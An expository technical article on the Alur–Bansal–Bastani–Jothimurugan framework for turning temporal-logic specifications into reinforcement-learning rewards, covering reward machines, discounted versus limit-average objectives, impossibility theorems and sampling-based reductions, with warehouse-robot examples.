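# Turning Logical Specifications into Rewards: The Reinforcement Learning Framework of Suguman Bansal and Co-authors

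## The problem: a task stated in logic, a learner that needs rewards

Reinforcement learning methods train an agent by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment whose workings it does not know, receives a numerical reward after each action, and adjusts its behaviour to maximise the total reward. Temporal logic is a language for stating what should happen over time, for instance that something should happen eventually, or never. A person can often state a task quite directly in temporal logic, but the standard learning algorithms accept only rewards.

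*Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, a tutorial by Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues (2025), uses the example of a robot that moves boxes around a warehouse. The robot should eventually reach a target location and always avoid obstacles. If g means "at the target" and o means "at an obstacle", the task can be written as Eventually g ∧ Always ¬o. The problem is whether a program can turn this formula into a reward so that any behaviour that earns the most reward also has the best chance of satisfying the formula. The program must do this without knowing the probabilities of where each move will lead. Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021) formalize this question in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, and much of their answer is no.

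The usual alternative is to write the reward by hand, which is easy to get wrong. *Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 article in *Communications of the ACM* with the same title as the tutorial, describes the decisions a designer faces, such as whether to reward the robot after every box or only after several. The robot may never move if it is rewarded only for avoiding obstacles, and it may take dangerous shortcuts if the reward for delivery is too large. Jothimurugan and colleagues argue that the difficulty comes from confusing the job of stating what the agent should accomplish with the job of choosing rewards that help it learn.

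The slides for *Compositional Reinforcement Learning from Logical Specifications* (Bansal, Jothimurugan and colleagues, 2021) contain a hand-written reward for a slightly longer task: visit region S1 or S2, then S3, and always avoid O. The code returns −10 in O, 1 on reaching S3 after S1 or S2, and 0 otherwise. A counter records whether the robot has made its first stop and resets after each arrival in S3, so the robot can earn the 1 repeatedly. A robot that enters O once and then repeats the route many times can therefore finish with a positive total, if later rewards do not shrink too fast, even though entering O means it has failed the task. The choice of −10 and 1 lets later rewards make up for entering O, which the task does not allow.

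Rajeev Alur, Suguman Bansal, Osbert Bastani and Kishor Jothimurugan developed the theory jointly and were all at the University of Pennsylvania when they wrote the 2021 paper. The paper came out in 2022 in *Principles of Systems Design*, a volume of essays for computer scientist Thomas A. Henzinger's sixtieth birthday. Bansal was a postdoctoral fellow at Pennsylvania from July 2020 to August 2022, with Alur as her mentor, and has been an assistant professor at Georgia Tech since January 2023. The four also wrote the 2025 tutorial and the February 2026 *Communications* article, which both restate the results for a wider audience.

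The written summary of Bansal's 2022 keynote, *Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, argues for logic because many desirable properties are more natural to write as formulas, and because a formula lets people test and verify the policy after training. It also reports that no algorithm can offer PAC-MDP, a standard learning guarantee, for tasks of the form "never leave the safe states". The abstract of the keynote itself, *Logical Reasoning in Reinforcement Learning*, names the lack of guarantees as the key challenge for reinforcement learning and continues: "Logic and formal reasoning can address some of these issues, or can they?" The abstract of Bansal's 2025 talk, *Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, repeats the question. Bansal gives "Trustworthy AI" as the long-term goal of this research.

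The claim about checking is sound but modest. A check can show that a finished policy fails the formula, but it does not help a learner find a policy that satisfies it. The *Communications* version of *Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning* also acknowledges that the user must supply an appropriate formula, and that logic adds little when the task is just to reach a single hard-to-reach place.

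### The environment and what the learner sees of it

Alur and colleagues model the environment as a Markov decision process (MDP). It has finitely many states, which make up the set $S$, and finitely many actions, which make up the set $A$. The agent starts in the state $s_0$, and $P(s,a,s')$ is the chance that taking action $a$ in state $s$ leads to $s'$. The shorthand for the whole process is $\mathcal{M} = (S, A, s_0, P)$.

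Jothimurugan and colleagues use an MDP with four states, which can be pictured as a corner of the warehouse. The robot starts at a junction and can either take a shortcut down a busy aisle or go to a gate. If it takes the shortcut, it reaches the target with probability 1/2, and with probability 1/2 it runs into a shelf and stays stuck forever. If it goes to the gate, then at every step the gate opens with some probability $c > 0$ and the robot passes through to the target; otherwise it waits. Once the robot reaches the target, it stays there.

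A run is an infinite sequence $s_0 a_0 s_1 a_1 \ldots$ of states and actions. A policy is a rule for picking the next action, possibly at random, based on the run so far. A policy is called positional if its choice depends only on the current state. In the warehouse, only the choice at the junction matters, so the only two policies that do not randomise are taking the shortcut and going to the gate.

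The probability of each finite beginning of a run is the product, over its steps, of the probability that the policy picks the action and the probability under $P$ that the action leads to the next state. Under the gate policy, for example, the robot waits exactly $k$ extra steps at the gate with probability $(1-c)^k c$. A task like "always avoid obstacles" requires probabilities for sets of infinite runs, which are uniquely determined by the probabilities of the finite beginnings.

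If $P$ were known, computing a good policy would be a matter for reactive synthesis, an established field with its own algorithms and tools. In reinforcement learning the learner knows the states, the actions and the starting point, but not $P$. Its only access to the environment is a simulator, which may be a program or the robot itself, with two functions:

- reset() puts the environment back in its initial state.
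- step(a) performs action $a$ in the current state, draws the next state according to $P$, and returns it.

Some researchers study learners that cannot reset. Alur and colleagues allow resets, and believe that their results hold without them too.

### Rewards, with and without memory

In the paper, a specification is anything that gives each policy $\pi$ a value $J(\pi)$, and a task is an MDP together with a specification. The learner tries to find a policy with the largest possible value, $J^*$. A policy whose value is within $\varepsilon$ of $J^*$ is called $\varepsilon$-optimal and is often good enough.

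The most common specification is a reward function $R(s,a,s')$, which assigns a number to each transition. It has no memory, but some tasks require it. Jothimurugan and colleagues give the example of a robot that must go to a target and then return to where it started. In a corridor between the two places, the right reward depends on which leg of the trip the robot is on. A reward machine solves this by adding a finite set $U$ of memory states. It starts in $u_0$, moves from $u_i$ to $u_{i+1}$ according to the environment state $s_{i+1} $ that the robot enters, and can give a different reward for the same transition depending on $u_i$. The counter in the hand-written code above is a memory of this kind with two states, while a plain reward function is a reward machine with only one state.

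Let $r_i$ be the reward at step $i$. An infinite run produces infinitely many rewards, and there are two standard ways to boil them down to one number. The discounted sum uses a discount factor $\gamma$ strictly between 0 and 1:

$$\sum_{i=0}^{\infty} \gamma^i r_i .$$

The value of a policy is the expectation of this sum. (A less standard variant lets the discount factor depend on the state, so that the weight of a reward is the product of the factors met on the way to it.) The limit average instead looks at the mean reward over the first $t$ steps and lets $t$ grow:

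$$J(\pi) = \liminf_{t \to \infty} \; \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=0}^{t-1} r_i\right].$$

The "lim inf" is there because the averages need not settle down; it takes the lowest level to which they keep returning.

The two can rank policies differently. Suppose the robot earns 1 for each step it begins at the target and 0 elsewhere. For the discounted sum, Jothimurugan and colleagues compute a value of $\gamma/(2(1-\gamma))$ for the shortcut and

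$$\frac{c\,\gamma^2}{(1-\gamma)(1-\gamma+\gamma c)}$$

for the gate. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $c = 0.1$ these come to 4.5 and about 4.26, so the shortcut wins, even though it wrecks the robot half the time. If the gate opens with probability 0.5 instead, the gate policy is worth about 7.36 and wins easily. Under the limit average the shortcut is worth 1/2 and the gate 1, however small $c$ is, because a finite wait disappears from a long-run average.

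### Tasks stated on labels

A reward function is tied to one state space because it refers to particular states, but a logical task should make sense in any warehouse. To make this possible, Alur and colleagues fix a set of basic propositions, such as g and o, and assume that the simulator reports which of them hold in each state. The propositions that hold in a state form its label. The target has the label {g}, the shelf has {o}, and the junction and the gate have empty labels. Every run then yields an infinite sequence of labels. An abstract reward machine works like a reward machine, but its memory and rewards depend only on this sequence, not on the underlying states or actions.

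A logical specification picks out a set of label sequences as the good ones, and the value of a policy is the probability that its run produces a good one. The two simplest kinds are these:

- Reachability: given a set $X$ of goal propositions, at least one label in the sequence contains a member of $X$. "Eventually g" is reachability with $X = \{g\}$.
- Safety: given a set $X$ of permitted propositions, no label ever contains anything outside $X$. In the warehouse "never o" is safety with $X = \{g\}$.

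Linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli introduced in 1977, covers both and much more. Its formulas combine the propositions with "or", "not" and two operators about time. "Next φ" holds if φ is true one step later. "φ until ψ" holds if ψ comes true at some point and φ is true at every step before that. The formula ◇φ, read "eventually φ", is short for "true until φ", and □φ, read "always φ", is short for "not eventually not φ". The robot's task becomes ◇g ∧ □¬o. Nested operators can express tasks without an end point. For example, □◇b, "always eventually b", requires b to hold infinitely often, as for a robot that must keep coming back to inspect a room.

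The shortcut has value 1/2 and the gate policy has value 1 under ◇g, □¬o and their conjunction. These values hold for every positive $c$, because the gate eventually opens with probability 1. The mismatch is that the discounted sum penalizes a long wait and the formula does not.

### What a learner can guarantee

Alur and colleagues describe a learning algorithm as a loop. In each round it resets the simulator or takes a step, then outputs its current best guess at an optimal policy. This produces a sequence of policies $\pi_1, \pi_2, \ldots$, and they ask for one of two guarantees about it.

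An algorithm learns a class of specifications in the limit if, for every environment and every specification in the class, the values $J(\pi_n)$ converge to $J^*$ with probability 1. The definition does not limit how long convergence takes, and it provides no way to tell whether the current policy is good yet.

The stronger demand is PAC-MDP, where PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". Here the user chooses a tolerance $\varepsilon$ and a failure probability $p$. With probability at least $1-p$, the number of rounds in which the output policy is not $\varepsilon$-optimal must stay below a bound

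$$N = h\left(|S|,\, |A|,\, |\varphi|,\, \tfrac{1}{p},\, \tfrac{1}{\varepsilon}\right),$$

where $|\varphi|$ is the size of the specification. The function $h$ can be any function at all; if it is polynomial in $|S|$, $|A|$, $1/p$ and $1/\varepsilon$, the algorithm counts as efficient. What matters more is the input that $h$ lacks. The transition probabilities do not appear in it, so one bound has to cover every environment of a given size. At the gate, the robot needs on average $1/c$ steps before it passes through once, and $N$ may not grow to allow for a small $c$.

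Discounted sums have both guarantees. Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of how much each action is worth in each state, learns in the limit, and other algorithms are PAC-MDP and efficient. The guarantees are weaker for limit averages, where variants of Q-learning converge only under some assumptions about the MDP. This is a strong reason to turn every task into a discounted sum.

### The usual recipe and its uneven guarantees

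By 2021 many researchers had built learners for logical tasks, and Alur and colleagues found that most of them followed the same four steps.

1. Translate the formula into an automaton, a finite machine that reads the labels and accepts exactly the runs that satisfy the formula. For the warehouse task three automaton states are enough: "not there yet", "arrived" and "failed". The label g moves the machine from the first to the second, and o sends it to "failed" for good. It accepts a run that gets to "arrived" and remains there.
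2. Form the product of the environment and the automaton. This is a new MDP whose states are pairs, one part for where the robot is and the other for how far the task has got.
3. Put rewards on the transitions of the product, so that a high discounted sum or limit average roughly corresponds to acceptance.
4. Run a standard algorithm such as Q-learning on the result.

Many of these methods worked well in experiments, but their theoretical guarantees varied. Some applied only to runs of a known finite length. Others showed convergence only when the best policy satisfies the formula with probability 1, which excludes any environment where some risk of failure is unavoidable. Some PAC guarantees required advance knowledge about the transition probabilities. Some reductions were correct for a suitable value of a parameter, such as the discount factor, but provided no method for finding that value.

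The warehouse example shows why this last kind of result may be of little help to a user. With a reward of 1 per step at the target, the gate gives the larger discounted sum exactly when $\gamma > 1/(1+c)$. A correct discount factor therefore always exists, but the threshold depends on $c$, which the learner does not know. It is about 0.990 for $c = 0.01$ and about 0.9999 for $c = 0.0001$.

Alur and colleagues concluded that no known algorithm for maximising the probability of satisfying an arbitrary LTL formula had either guarantee, and that nobody had proved such an algorithm impossible. They therefore defined exactly what it means to transform one task into another when $P$ is unknown, so that every published method could be judged by the same standard. The definitions also made it possible to prove some impossibility results, starting with one for the simplest case, in which only the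 objective changes and the environment stays the same.

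## Replacing the objective while keeping the environment

The simplest kind of transformation takes a task stated in logic and replaces it with another objective, such as a reward machine, for the same environment. Alur and colleagues call this a specification translation. A program receives the tuple $(S, A, s_0, L, \varphi)$, which contains the states, the actions, the initial state, the labels of the states and the original specification, and it computes a new specification $\varphi'$. The translation is optimality preserving if, for every choice of transition probabilities $P$, the environment $\mathcal{M} = (S, A, s_0, P, L)$ satisfies

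$$\Pi_{\text{opt}}(\mathcal{M}, \varphi') \subseteq \Pi_{\text{opt}}(\mathcal{M}, \varphi),$$

where $\Pi_{\text{opt}}(\mathcal{M}, \varphi)$ is the set of policies with the largest possible value under $\varphi$. In words, every policy that is best for the new objective must also be best for the original task. The reverse need not hold, so $\varphi'$ may give a low value to some policies that are perfectly good.

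The program must produce a reward without receiving $P$, and the inclusion must then hold whatever the probabilities are. If $P came first, the problem would be much easier, because a designer could compute an optimal policy with reactive synthesis tools and then reward the robot for following it. Most of the impossibility proofs below rely on this order. They take an arbitrary reward and then construct an environment in which maximizing it leads to the wrong policy.

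### Tasks with a deadline

Translation is easy if the first $H$ steps of a run determine whether it satisfies the formula. Jothimurugan and colleagues give a reward of 1 after $H$ steps if the formula holds and 0 otherwise, so the expected total reward is the probability of satisfying the formula. Discounting would multiply that single reward by the same constant for every policy, so it would not change the policies' ranking. The reward needs memory, but finite memory is enough because there are only finitely many histories of $H$ steps.

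Suppose the warehouse robot must reach the target within $H$ steps. The shortcut succeeds with probability 1/2, and the gate policy succeeds with probability $1-(1-c)^{H-1}$. With $c = 0.01$ and a deadline of 10 steps, the gate policy succeeds only about 9% of the time, so the shortcut is better. The gate policy is better if the deadline is 70 steps or more. The reward ranks the two policies correctly in both cases, even though the designer didn't know $c$.

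However, a long deadline cannot safely replace "eventually". For any $H$, a small enough $c$ makes the shortcut more likely than the gate policy to succeed within $H$ steps, even though the gate policy eventually reaches the target with probability 1. Jothimurugan and colleagues consider finite horizons sufficient for many practical tasks, but warn that a reward given only at the end can make learning very slow.

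### Why discounted rewards cannot express "eventually"

Suppose the robot has no deadline and instead receives a reward of 1 for each step that it begins at the target. With a discount factor of 0.99, the shortcut is worth 49.5. The gate policy is worth about 89.9 if $c = 0.1$, but only about 49.3 if $c = 0.01$. In the second case, a learner that maximises the reward will take the shortcut and wreck the robot half the time.

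The preference flips at the threshold given earlier, $\gamma = 1/(1+c)$, or equivalently $c = (1-\gamma)/\gamma$. Waiting $T$ steps at the gate multiplies the value of arriving by $\gamma^T$, so the gate policy is preferred only if the expected value of this factor, $c\gamma/(1-\gamma+\gamma c)$, is greater than the shortcut's success rate of 1/2. Raising $\gamma$ lowers the threshold on $c$, but never to zero. Very high discount factors also create a practical problem, because most algorithms for discounted rewards become less stable as $\gamma$ approaches 1 (Kazemi, Perez and colleagues, 2025, *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives*).

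The argument so far applies to only one reward. Alur and colleagues prove that no reward machine avoids the problem in general (their Theorem 1), even one that also rewards the robot for waiting at the gate or tracks how long it has waited. They use the same four-state layout, except that the shortcut succeeds with an adjustable probability $q$. For any reward machine and any discount factor, there are values of $q$ and $c$ for which a policy that maximises the reward does not maximise the probability of reaching the target.

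The proof assumes that some reward machine works for all values of $q$ and $c$, with its rewards scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and derives a contradiction:

1. Force a margin. Let the shortcut always succeed and the gate never open. Each policy now produces a single run. Let $G$ be the discounted reward for going straight to the target, and $W$ the discounted reward for waiting at the gate forever. Only the shortcut completes the task, so $G \geq W + \Delta$ for some $\Delta > 0$.
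2. Cut off the tail. All rewards after step $t$ add up to at most $\gamma^t/(1-\gamma)$. Choose $t$ large enough to make this at most $\Delta/2$. A run that spends $t$ steps waiting then earns at most $W + \Delta/2$, which is at most $G - \Delta/2$, whatever happens afterwards.
3. Slow the gate down. Choose $c > 0$ so small that the gate opens within those $t$ steps with probability at most $\Delta(1-\gamma)/8$. No run can earn more than $1/(1-\gamma)$, so early openings add at most $\Delta/8$. The gate policy is therefore worth at most $G - 3\Delta/8$.
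4. Make the shortcut slightly unreliable. Choose $q < 1$ so that $qG \geq G - \Delta/4$.

The shortcut now has the larger discounted reward, so maximizing the reward machine's discounted reward selects the wrong policy. The gate still opens eventually with probability 1, while the shortcut fails with probability $1-q$. For a reward of 1 per step at the target and $\gamma = 0.99$, the margin is 99 and $t = 70$ is long enough. With $c = 0.0018$ and $q = 0.75$, the discounted reward is 74.25 for the shortcut and about 15 for the gate policy.

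The proof relies only on distant rewards having a negligible effect on the discounted sum, which is true for any fixed discount factor. It doesn't use the reward machine's finite memory, so it also covers every discounted reward that depends on the history of the run, however complex that dependence is.

Alur and colleagues add that a small modification gives the same result for safety. For example, the robot could either park in an aisle, where a forklift hits it with a tiny probability at each step, or dash for a protected bay, which it reaches only one time in ten, crashing otherwise. A collision in the aisle is eventually certain, so dashing is the better policy for "never collide". But if the forklift is rare enough, the risk of being hit barely changes the discounted return from parking. If the reward gives a higher return for permanent safety than for an immediate crash, parking then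 earns more than dashing when the chance of reaching the bay is small enough.

### What limit averages can and cannot express

Limit averages do not have this problem, because a finite delay does not affect a long-run average. Alur and colleagues show that reachability and safety translate to abstract reward machines with limit averages (Theorem 2). The reachability machine has two memory states. It starts in $u_0$ and gives 0 at each step until a goal proposition appears in the label. It then gives 1 and moves to $u_1$, where it gives 1 at every step after that. A run that reaches the goal has a long-run average of 1 and any other run has an average of 0, so the value of a policy equals its probability of reaching the goal. For safety, a forbidden proposition replaces the goal proposition, and the designer replaces each reward $r$ with $1-r$. The robot then earns 1 per step until the first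 violation and 0 from then on.

This is stronger than the definition requires, because the two objectives agree on the value of every policy and one machine works for all environments. The same idea works for the full warehouse task, ◇g ∧ □¬o. The machine can use the three states of the automaton from the usual recipe and give a reward of 1 only in "arrived". Every run eventually settles in one of these states, so its average reward is either 0 or 1.

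The formula □◇b, "b infinitely often", is different because no finite number of steps determines whether a run satisfies it, since b may still recur forever or never hold again. Suppose b holds when the robot is inspecting a certain room. A patrol route takes the robot through the room once every 100 steps. Alternatively, the robot can try to enter through a faulty door. With probability 1/2 it gets in and stays there, so b holds at every step from then on, and with probability 1/2 it gets stuck outside forever. The patrol satisfies □◇b with probability 1 and the faulty door with probability 1/2. However, if the robot earns a reward of 1 at each step where b holds, the expected average reward per step is 0.01 for the patrol and 0.5 for the faulty door.

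A reward machine with more memory can fix this case by giving 1 at each step if b has held within the last 100 steps, which raises the patrol's average to 1. But if the patrol takes 10,000 steps, its average falls back to 0.01. By Theorem 3, every abstract reward machine with limit averages fails for □◇b in some environment.

The proof generalizes the long patrol to any abstract reward machine with rewards between 0 and 1. If the label is {b} at every step, or always empty, the machine must eventually enter a cycle because its memory is finite. Alur and colleagues compare the average rewards on these cycles. An environment could let the robot choose between b forever and b never, so every cycle with b at each step must have a higher average than every cycle without b. There are only finitely many of these cycles, so some fixed margin $\varepsilon > 0$ separates the averages of the two kinds.

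Next they look at a part of the machine's memory that it cannot leave once it has entered. This part contains a cycle without b, of some length $k$, and from a state on that cycle there is also a loop that begins with b and returns to the same state after $k'$ steps. Now repeat the b-free cycle $m$ times, then follow the loop once, and continue this way forever. The proposition b holds infinitely often, but the average reward exceeds that of the b-free cycle by at most

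$$\frac{k'}{mk+k'},$$

which a large $m$ makes smaller than $\varepsilon/2$. In the final environment, one action produces this diluted sequence with certainty. The other produces b at every step with a probability slightly below 1, and otherwise leads to a dead end without b. The reward machine gives the higher average to the second action, although only the first satisfies the formula with probability 1.

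Theorem 3 is narrower than Theorem 1. An abstract reward machine reads only labels, and in the proof Alur and colleagues choose the environment, including its states, after the machine is fixed. They did not rule out a translation that uses the states and actions to build a different reward machine for each environment. They left open, as Open Problem 1, whether such a translation to limit averages exists for all LTL formulas.

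### A reward machine that stores what the robot has seen

*Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (Le, Wagner and colleagues, 2024) proves that the answer is yes for all ω-regular tasks, which are those that a finite automaton reading infinite sequences can check. These include every task that can be written as an LTL formula.

Le and colleagues first show that reward functions without memory are not enough. In one example, a car can idle or drive to a petrol station and back, and its task is to visit the station exactly once. A correct policy makes one trip and then idles forever, so its limit average is the reward for idling. A policy that always idles has the same limit average but never visits the station. Any reward function that makes the correct policy optimal therefore makes always idling optimal too. Every move is deterministic, so the problem remains even if the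 designer knows the transition probabilities. A machine with three memory states solves it by counting visits as "none", "one" or "more" and giving a reward of 1 only in the state "one".

Discounted rewards lose information about the distant future, and limit averages without memory lose information about the beginning of a run. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) finds that these limitations also apply to whole rankings of policies. LTL and limit averages can express a ranking that discounted reward machines cannot. LTL and discounted rewards can express another ranking that limit averages cannot, because the policies differ only early in their runs.

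Memory is needed even for tasks like □◇b, where the beginning of the run does not matter. Le and colleagues prove this with an argument close to the one for Theorem 1. For example, if the robot waits outside a room whose door opens very rarely, and goes in for only one step each time it opens, its average reward is close to the reward for waiting, yet it inspects the room infinitely often. This example has only a few states, so a designer cannot tell from the environment's size how rare the visits will be.

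The construction of the successful reward machine starts with the usual product, in which each state records where the robot is and which state the automaton is in. Here the reward machine stores the automaton's state in its memory, so the environment does not change. Le and colleagues then use the standard fact that, with probability 1, a run of such a product ends up in an end component. An end component is a set of states and actions within which the robot can stay forever and get from any state to any other. The run satisfies the task if the states it keeps visiting meet the automaton's acceptance condition.

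A reward of 1 at every step in an accepting end component can go to a robot that never satisfies the specification. Suppose the robot is next to the inspection room and can either walk in and out or stand still. The room and the spot outside it both belong to an accepting component for □◇b, so a robot that stands still outside would collect the full reward without ever inspecting anything. Le and colleagues therefore select smaller accepting components that contain only one action per state. The robot receives 1 per step as long as it takes the selected actions, which force it to visit every state in the component again and again. If it deviates, it receives no reward from then on.

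This version works if the designer knows which transitions are possible, even without knowing their probabilities. To remove that assumption, Le and colleagues let the reward machine store every transition of the product that the robot has seen so far. The memory has the form $(q, f, E)$, where $q$ is the state of the automaton, $E$ is the set of transitions seen, and $f$ is a flag that records whether the robot has deviated. The machine selects components using only $E$. Whenever the robot sees a new transition, the machine adds it to $E$ and clears the flag, because the components may have changed.

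The stored set may be misleading at first. A route may look like a safe loop only because the robot has not yet seen the rare transition that leads out of it, and until then the machine gives rewards for following the route. These mistakes do not affect the limit average, because if the robot keeps taking the same actions, it will eventually see all their possible outcomes with probability 1. The stored set then describes the loop correctly.

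The proof that the translation preserves optimality (Theorem 12) uses two inequalities. Here $J_{\text{avg}}(\pi)$ is the limit average of a policy $\pi$, and $J_\varphi(\pi)$ is its probability of satisfying the task.

- For every policy, $J_{\text{avg}}(\pi) \leq J_\varphi(\pi)$. A run has an average of 1 only if it stays in a component that looks accepting, and with probability 1 such a component really is accepting.
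- For every policy $\pi$ there is a policy $\pi'$ with $J_{\text{avg}}(\pi') \geq J_\varphi(\pi)$. The new policy follows $\pi$ until it enters one of the true accepting components and then takes the selected actions forever.

The best achievable average therefore equals the best achievable probability of satisfying the task, and any policy that attains the best average also attains the best probability. The same inequalities show that a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best average is also within $\varepsilon$ of the best probability.

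None of this contradicts Theorem 3. On the 100-step patrol, an abstract reward machine reads 99 empty labels in a row and cannot distinguish the route from a dead end with the same labels. The machine of Le and colleagues reads states, so it can detect that the route returns to the room. After reading the whole loop, it gives a reward of 1 at every step of the patrol, which makes the patrol worth 1 and the faulty door 1/2.

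The machine can be very large, because the number of possible sets $E$ grows exponentially with the number of transitions. In the four-state warehouse with two actions and a three-state automaton, the product has up to 96 possible transitions, which gives up to $2^{96}$, or about $8 \times 10^{28}$, sets. A single run passes through at most 97 of them, because $E$ only grows, but different runs can pass through different sets, and a standard learner treats each set as a new situation. If the designer knows which transitions are possible, the machine need only be about as large as the automaton, a size that Le and colleagues conjecture to be minimal. In practice, the theorem mostly shows that a translation exists, at least until someone finds a way to share what the robot learns between similar memory states.

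Kazemi and colleagues use a much smaller reward machine, the same size as the automaton, but it works only for some tasks and environments. The task must remain satisfied if any finite sequence is added in front, as is true of □◇b but not of "never hit an obstacle". The robot must also be able to get from every state to every other, which excludes a warehouse where it can get stuck at a shelf. Their machine lets the learner reset the automaton at any time for a penalty, which must be large enough that resetting forever is not worthwhile. They tuned the penalty by hand in their main comparison, where 1 was enough for eight of the ten benchmarks and the other two used 2 and 150. The penalty needed depends on the unknown transition probabilities, so this method does not meet the definition of an optimality-preserving specification translation.

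## Changing the environment as well as the objective

Theorem 1 rules out discounted rewards only if the environment stays the same. A program could also change the environment, for instance by giving the robot a memory or by ending some runs at random. The learner still doesn't know the transition probabilities, so it must be able to run the new environment using only the simulator of the old one. Alur and colleagues call such a change a sampling-based reduction. The reduction is step-wise if each step in the new environment uses at most one step in the old one.

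For example, the new simulator could toss a fair coin at every step and let the robot act only on heads. The gate in the warehouse would then open with probability $c/2$ per step instead of $c$, and the designer could do this without knowing $c$. A step-wise reduction cannot double the probability, because that would take more than one real attempt per step.

### The parts of a reduction

The program receives the same input as before, $(S, A, s_0, L, \varphi)$, and never sees $P$. Under Definition 4 it computes new states $\bar S$, new actions $\bar A$, an initial state $\bar s_0$, new labels, a new specification $\varphi'$ and five functions:

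- $\beta(\bar s)$ is the real state stored inside the new state $\bar s$. The real simulator can only start in $s_0$, so $\beta(\bar s_0) = s_0$.
- $q_1(\bar s, \bar a, \bar s')$ is the probability that the new environment moves from $\bar s$ to $\bar s'$ without a real step. It is zero unless both contain the same real state.
- $\alpha(\bar s, \bar a)$ is the distribution from which the simulator draws a real action $a$ if it does take a real step.
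- $q_2(\bar s, \bar a, a, \bar s')$ governs the choice of the new state after the real step. Several new states may contain the same real state, and $q_2$ divides the probability among them.
- $f$ turns every policy for the new environment into a policy for the old one.

Let $s$ and $s'$ be the real states stored in $\bar s$ and $\bar s'$. If the learner chooses $\bar a$, the new environment moves from $\bar s$ to $\bar s'$ with probability

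$$\bar P = q_1 + \sum_{a \in A} \alpha(a)\, q_2(a)\, P(s, a, s'),$$

where $\alpha(a)$ is the probability of drawing the real action $a$, and $q_1$ and $q_2(a)$ are the values of those two functions for this move.

Let $p$ be the total probability of moving without a real step, the sum of $q_1$ over all $\bar s'$. The definition requires that, for every real action and every real state $s'$, the values of $q_2$ for the new states containing $s'$ add up to $1-p$, so the probability of taking a real step cannot depend on where that step leads. This condition also makes the new probabilities add up to 1. In the coin example, $p$ is 1/2 and $q_2$ is 1/2 for every outcome, so the gate opens with probability $c/2$.

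The formula contains $P$, but the learner can sample from $\bar P$ without knowing it. Resetting the new simulator puts it in $\bar s_0$ and resets the real one. A step with action $\bar a$ works as follows (Algorithm 1):

1. With probability $p$, draw the next state in proportion to $q_1$ and leave the real simulator alone.
2. Otherwise, draw a real action $a$ from $\alpha(\bar s, \bar a)$ and call step(a), which returns a real state $s'$.
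3. Among the new states that contain $s'$, draw one with probability $q_2/(1-p)$.

The reduction is optimality preserving (Definition 5) if, for every environment and every specification it covers,

$$f\big(\Pi_{\text{opt}}(\bar{\mathcal M}, \varphi')\big) \subseteq \Pi_{\text{opt}}(\mathcal M, \varphi).$$

As with translations, the program must fix all its choices first, and the inclusion must then hold for every $P$.

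### Adding memory and random endings

The simplest useful reduction moves the memory of a reward machine into the environment. The new states are pairs $(s, u)$ of a real state and a memory state. Every step is a real step with the action the learner chose, so $q_1 = 0$. After the robot enters $s'$, the machine's transition rule updates $u$. The reward now depends only on the current pair, the action and the next pair, so a plain reward function is enough. For the robot that must visit a target and return, each place in the corridor becomes two states, one for each leg of the trip. The function $f$ produces a policy that keeps track of $u$ itself. Every policy keeps its value, so the reduction preserves optimality for both discounted sums and limit averages.

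Theorem 4 replaces state-dependent discount factors with a single factor by adding random endings to the environment. Suppose the factor is 0.9 in a busy aisle and 0.99 everywhere else. The new environment uses 0.99 throughout and adds a sink, a state that the robot can never leave and that yields no reward. Each time the robot acts in the aisle, it goes to the sink with probability $1 - 0.9/0.99$, or about 0.09. On average, later rewards are therefore multiplied by $0.99 \times 0.9/0.99 = 0.9$, the aisle's original discount factor.

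The sink also cuts off the aisle's own reward 9% of the time. To compensate, the program multiplies that reward by $0.99/0.9 = 1.1$. A reward of 10 becomes 11, which the robot receives with probability 10/11, so its expected value is still 10. In general, if $\gamma_{\max}$ is the largest discount factor, the sink probability in state $s$ is $1 - \gamma(s)/\gamma_{\max}$, and the program multiplies the rewards there by $\gamma_{\max}/\gamma(s)$.

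This construction needs a small extension of Definition 4, which requires the stored real state to stay the same when there is no real step. The robot can enter the same sink from any state, so no single stored state would always meet this requirement. Alur and colleagues also allow the new simulator to reset the real one in the middle of a run, so the sink can store $s_0$.

### Paying the robot at accepting states

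For LTL, most methods start with the product of the environment and an automaton. Many use a limit-deterministic Büchi automaton, which accepts a run that visits accepting states infinitely often and may have to guess before it becomes deterministic. For ◇□g, "eventually stay at the target forever", it must guess when the permanent stay begins. The learner makes this guess through an extra "jump" action, and if the robot leaves the target afterwards, the run fails. In *Eventual Discounting Temporal Logic Counterfactual Experience Replay* (Voloshin, Verma and Yue, 2023), a jump changes the automaton's state while the robot stays where it is. Under Definition 4, this is a move with $q_1 = 1$.

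Hasanbeig and colleagues proposed a fixed positive reward at each accepting state and 0 elsewhere, with ordinary discounting. Like the limit-average reward in the faulty-door example, this favours frequent visits. Voloshin and colleagues give an example with two actions. Action A leads to a loop that visits an accepting state every second step. Action B leads with probability $\alpha$ to an accepting state where the robot stays, and otherwise to a dead end. If each visit earns 1, the discounted values are

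$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma^2} \text{ for A} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{\alpha}{1-\gamma} \text{ for B}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\alpha = 0.75$, A is worth about 50 and B is worth 75, so the learner picks B and fails a quarter of the time. Voloshin and colleagues conclude that B is worth more for any $\gamma$ once $\alpha$ exceeds 1/2, but their formula gives the condition $\alpha > 1/(1+\gamma)$, which approaches 1/2 only as $\gamma$ approaches 1. A higher discount factor therefore makes this mistake more likely, although it helps at the warehouse gate.

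### A random exit after each accepting step

*Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2018) adds a sink to the product and makes reaching it the new task. At every accepting transition, the robot goes to the sink with probability $1-\zeta$, where the user chooses $\zeta$ between 0 and 1. A run with infinitely many accepting transitions reaches the sink with probability 1, however far apart they are, so the method does not reward frequency. A run with only $k$ of them reaches it with probability $1-\zeta^k$, which is small if $\zeta$ is close to 1.

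The new task is a reachability task, so a reward of 1 per step in the sink turns it into a limit-average objective. In practice, the learner doesn't have to build the sink. *Alternating Good-for-MDP Automata* (2022) describes a program that instead tosses a biased coin at each accepting transition and rewards the learner with probability $1-\zeta$.

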